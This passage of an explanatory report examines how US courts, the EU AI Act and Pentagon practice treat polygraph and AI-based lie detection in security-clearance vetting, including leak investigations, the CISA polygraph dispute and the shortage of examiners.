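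The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it could not. The justices thought that an "outside, nonexpert body" could not reasonably review a prediction about whether someone might endanger national security. They also thought two standards of proof conflicted. The board normally requires an agency to show that its case is more likely right than wrong, but an agency may grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security. An official can therefore deny a clearance over a doubt too weak to meet the board's standard. The board may check only whether the agency had cause to deny the clearance, whether it actually denied it, and whether it could have moved the employee to a job that didn't require one.

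The D.C. Circuit (2024) applied this rule to a polygraph case, *Lee v. Garland*. The FBI had revoked the clearance of Lee, an employee, after Lee failed tests in 2013 and 2014. The examiner in the second test thought Lee's breathing indicated deception. According to FEDweek, a Justice Department committee then ordered a third test, which ended when Lee refused to answer more questions about information given to the media. The FBI fired Lee. Lee sued, alleging that the FBI had discriminated based on race and national origin and had punished Lee for protected speech.

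The judges unanimously held that they could not consider these claims, including the constitutional ones, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, so they did not have to decide whether the examiner had read Lee's breathing correctly. An employee who believed that an AI program had misread their breathing, or flagged one ethnic group more often than others, would face the same barrier in that court.

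*Egan* does not block every claim. In *Romero v. Department of Defense* (2008), another federal appeals court held that the board could examine whether the Pentagon had followed its own procedures in revoking a clearance. An employee might get further by arguing that officials had used an unapproved tool than by arguing that the tool was wrong. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against a former DHS worker but described *Egan* as a "nonjurisdictional limit" on review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). That term normally means that a court can hear the case but must still respect the limit.

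Congress may be able to change this. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argued that *Egan* began as a question about what Congress had intended, and that the Court strayed from that question into remarks about presidential power. If Fisher is right, Congress could order agencies to disclose an AI tool's error rates and allow an independent review of its scores, though a president might object.

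#### Polygraph evidence in military trials

Judges usually keep polygraph results out of criminal trials. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman whose urine test had shown methamphetamine wanted to present polygraph evidence at his court-martial. The examiner had found no deception when he denied using drugs. The Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excludes such evidence, noting that scientists had not agreed on whether it was reliable.

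Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, noted the inconsistency in the government arguing against the reliability of a test that it used to vet its own staff. A criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence than a decision to deny someone access to secrets. That difference could justify using the test for vetting, but only if officials treat its results as weak evidence.

The rule excludes polygraph results and examiners' opinions, but not a confession made during the examination. An AI reading of a polygraph chart would probably be excluded too. The rule doesn't mention eye tests or voice analysis, so military judges would have to decide whether they are reliable enough to admit under the general rules for expert evidence.

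### How European law differs

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not clearly cover every lie detector, because deception is not an emotion. A program that labeled an employee "afraid" would fall under it, but the maker of a program that labeled the employee "deceptive" might argue that the ban did not apply.

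The act separately classes polygraphs and similar AI tools as high-risk when police or border and immigration authorities use them. Their makers would have to test and document them, and people would have to oversee their use. A border system like iBorderCtrl would be high-risk under these rules. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

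The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A European defense ministry could therefore probably vet its intelligence staff with a tool that the act would forbid in an ordinary office. The United States also leaves security vetting largely outside its main restrictions on lie detectors. Its exemption is wider in one respect, since it covers the federal government as an employer even when national security is not involved.

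### The search for leakers

In October 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon planned to give headquarters staff random polygraph tests. According to an excerpt in *Pentagon Plans Random Polygraphs for Leakers*, published by the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, a draft memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg would have required everyone in the Office of the Defense Secretary and on the Joint Staff, more than 5,000 people, to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A second document would have set up random tests for the same staff, with no stated limit on who could face one. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the reporting "untrue and irresponsible" but declined to answer questions about the documents.

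The law already allows random tests for people with top-secret access, which many of these employees presumably have. Officials would have needed some other authority to test employees with neither that access nor similarly sensitive duties. The nondisclosure agreement also covered all "non-public information", whereas the standard counterintelligence test includes questions about classified information but not about leaks of unclassified material.

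Roughly 50 Joint Staff members took polygraph tests over the munitions leaks in August 2026. The New York Times called the inquiry's scope unprecedented in the modern military, according to The Conway Daily Sun.

Before a polygraph test in a leak investigation, as in a criminal one, Pentagon rules require an interview and a reasonable belief that the person was involved or knows something. Investigators could reasonably believe this of 50 people if all of them had handled the same munitions figures. To test anyone without such grounds, they would have needed to rely on the rules for random screening. It is not publicly known which rules they used.

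These inquiries reveal little about the polygraph's accuracy, because nobody has published how many people failed or established who leaked. If all 50 passed, they might all be innocent, or the test might have missed a leaker. Even a confession would not show how many innocent people had failed.

#### The dispute at the cybersecurity agency

The consequences of a polygraph result depend heavily on what officials do with it, as a case outside the Pentagon shows. In July 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), took a polygraph to gain access to a highly sensitive intelligence program. Politico reported in December 2025 that the result was unfavorable. By then, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, had suspended access to classified information for six career employees who helped arrange the test and put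 them on leave.

The department alleged that the six employees had misled the agency's new leaders about whether the program required a polygraph. *Steady State Letter To House Committee* (2025), from The Steady State, an advocacy group of former national security professionals, argued that the employees were only carrying out a requirement set by the intelligence agency that owned the program. The group objected that the employees had lost their access while the department had taken no publicly known steps to assess the acting director's polygraph result.

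Dan Meyer, a lawyer who handles clearance cases, told Federal News Network that it was an open question whether the acting director should have taken the test at all, and whether the result amounted to a failure. Meyer thought the appropriate authority should have settled the first question before the test. He said there should be no exceptions if the position required a polygraph.

An unfavorable result does not prove that the acting director lied. The Steady State itself asked whether the examiner had found signs of deception or reached no conclusion, and whether the acting director had disclosed anything of concern. The case is better evidence about the safeguards, because it suggests the consequences of a test can depend on rank. An AI program could apply the same threshold to a director and a junior analyst, but people would still decide which results to pursue.

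### Whether a shortage of examiners explains the interest in AI

A shortage of examiners would make automation more attractive to agencies. In July 2025, a blog for people with security clearances reported that the number of examiners had fallen by about 30 percent after the government offered staff incentives to leave. According to *Number of Federal Polygraph Operators Reportedly Down About 30%* (2025), also from AntiPolygraph.org, the blog's author, Marko Hakamaa, attributed the figure to one unnamed person at an intelligence agency. Hakamaa did not say when the decline began, and the figure may cover only the intelligence agencies.

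DCSA counted almost 1,000 federal examiners in March 2025. If 30 percent left, the government would lose nearly 300, and NCCA trains only about 100 a year. New Pentagon examiners must also complete an internship of at least six months and 25 supervised examinations, so even a smaller loss could take years to make up.

The shortage cannot have started the Pentagon's project, which was already under way in 2023, but it could be a reason to continue. Software that only scores charts would save examiners little time, because interviews take up most of their day. An automated interviewer would save far more, but the rules currently bar that kind of tool from screening.

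### The arguments over security and civil liberties

Officials who support testing can cite *Egan*, in which the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a security clearance. One trusted employee can expose military plans or get an informant killed, so the government does not have to wait for proof before withholding secrets. Under SEAD 4, officials must resolve "any doubt" in favor of national security. The munitions leaks concerned a war in progress, and an enemy could use knowledge of which missiles were running short. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the first version of SEAD 2, in 2014, kept polygraph screening despite scientists' doubts and let agencies start new programs.

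The civil liberties argument is that these powers leave an innocent person with little protection. Employees can refuse a test, but may lose access to their work if they do. They can appeal, but the official who suspended them may make the final decision. The threat of a test may also discourage people from talking to journalists about matters that are not secret. Pentagon rules forbid examiners to ask about political beliefs unrelated to an investigation, which should rule out a test of political loyalty. But an employee who thinks an examiner has broken that rule must rely mainly on the Pentagon to enforce it.

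The security argument is a good reason to let agencies act on limited evidence, but not to let them use a tool whose errors nobody has measured. Because very few of the people screened are spies, acting on "any doubt" could affect hundreds of innocent employees for each guilty one. Agencies could reduce the harm and still keep the test, for instance by letting an independent expert with a security clearance rerun a disputed score and see the program's error rates. Employees could then challenge mistakes without the agency revealing its methods to the public.
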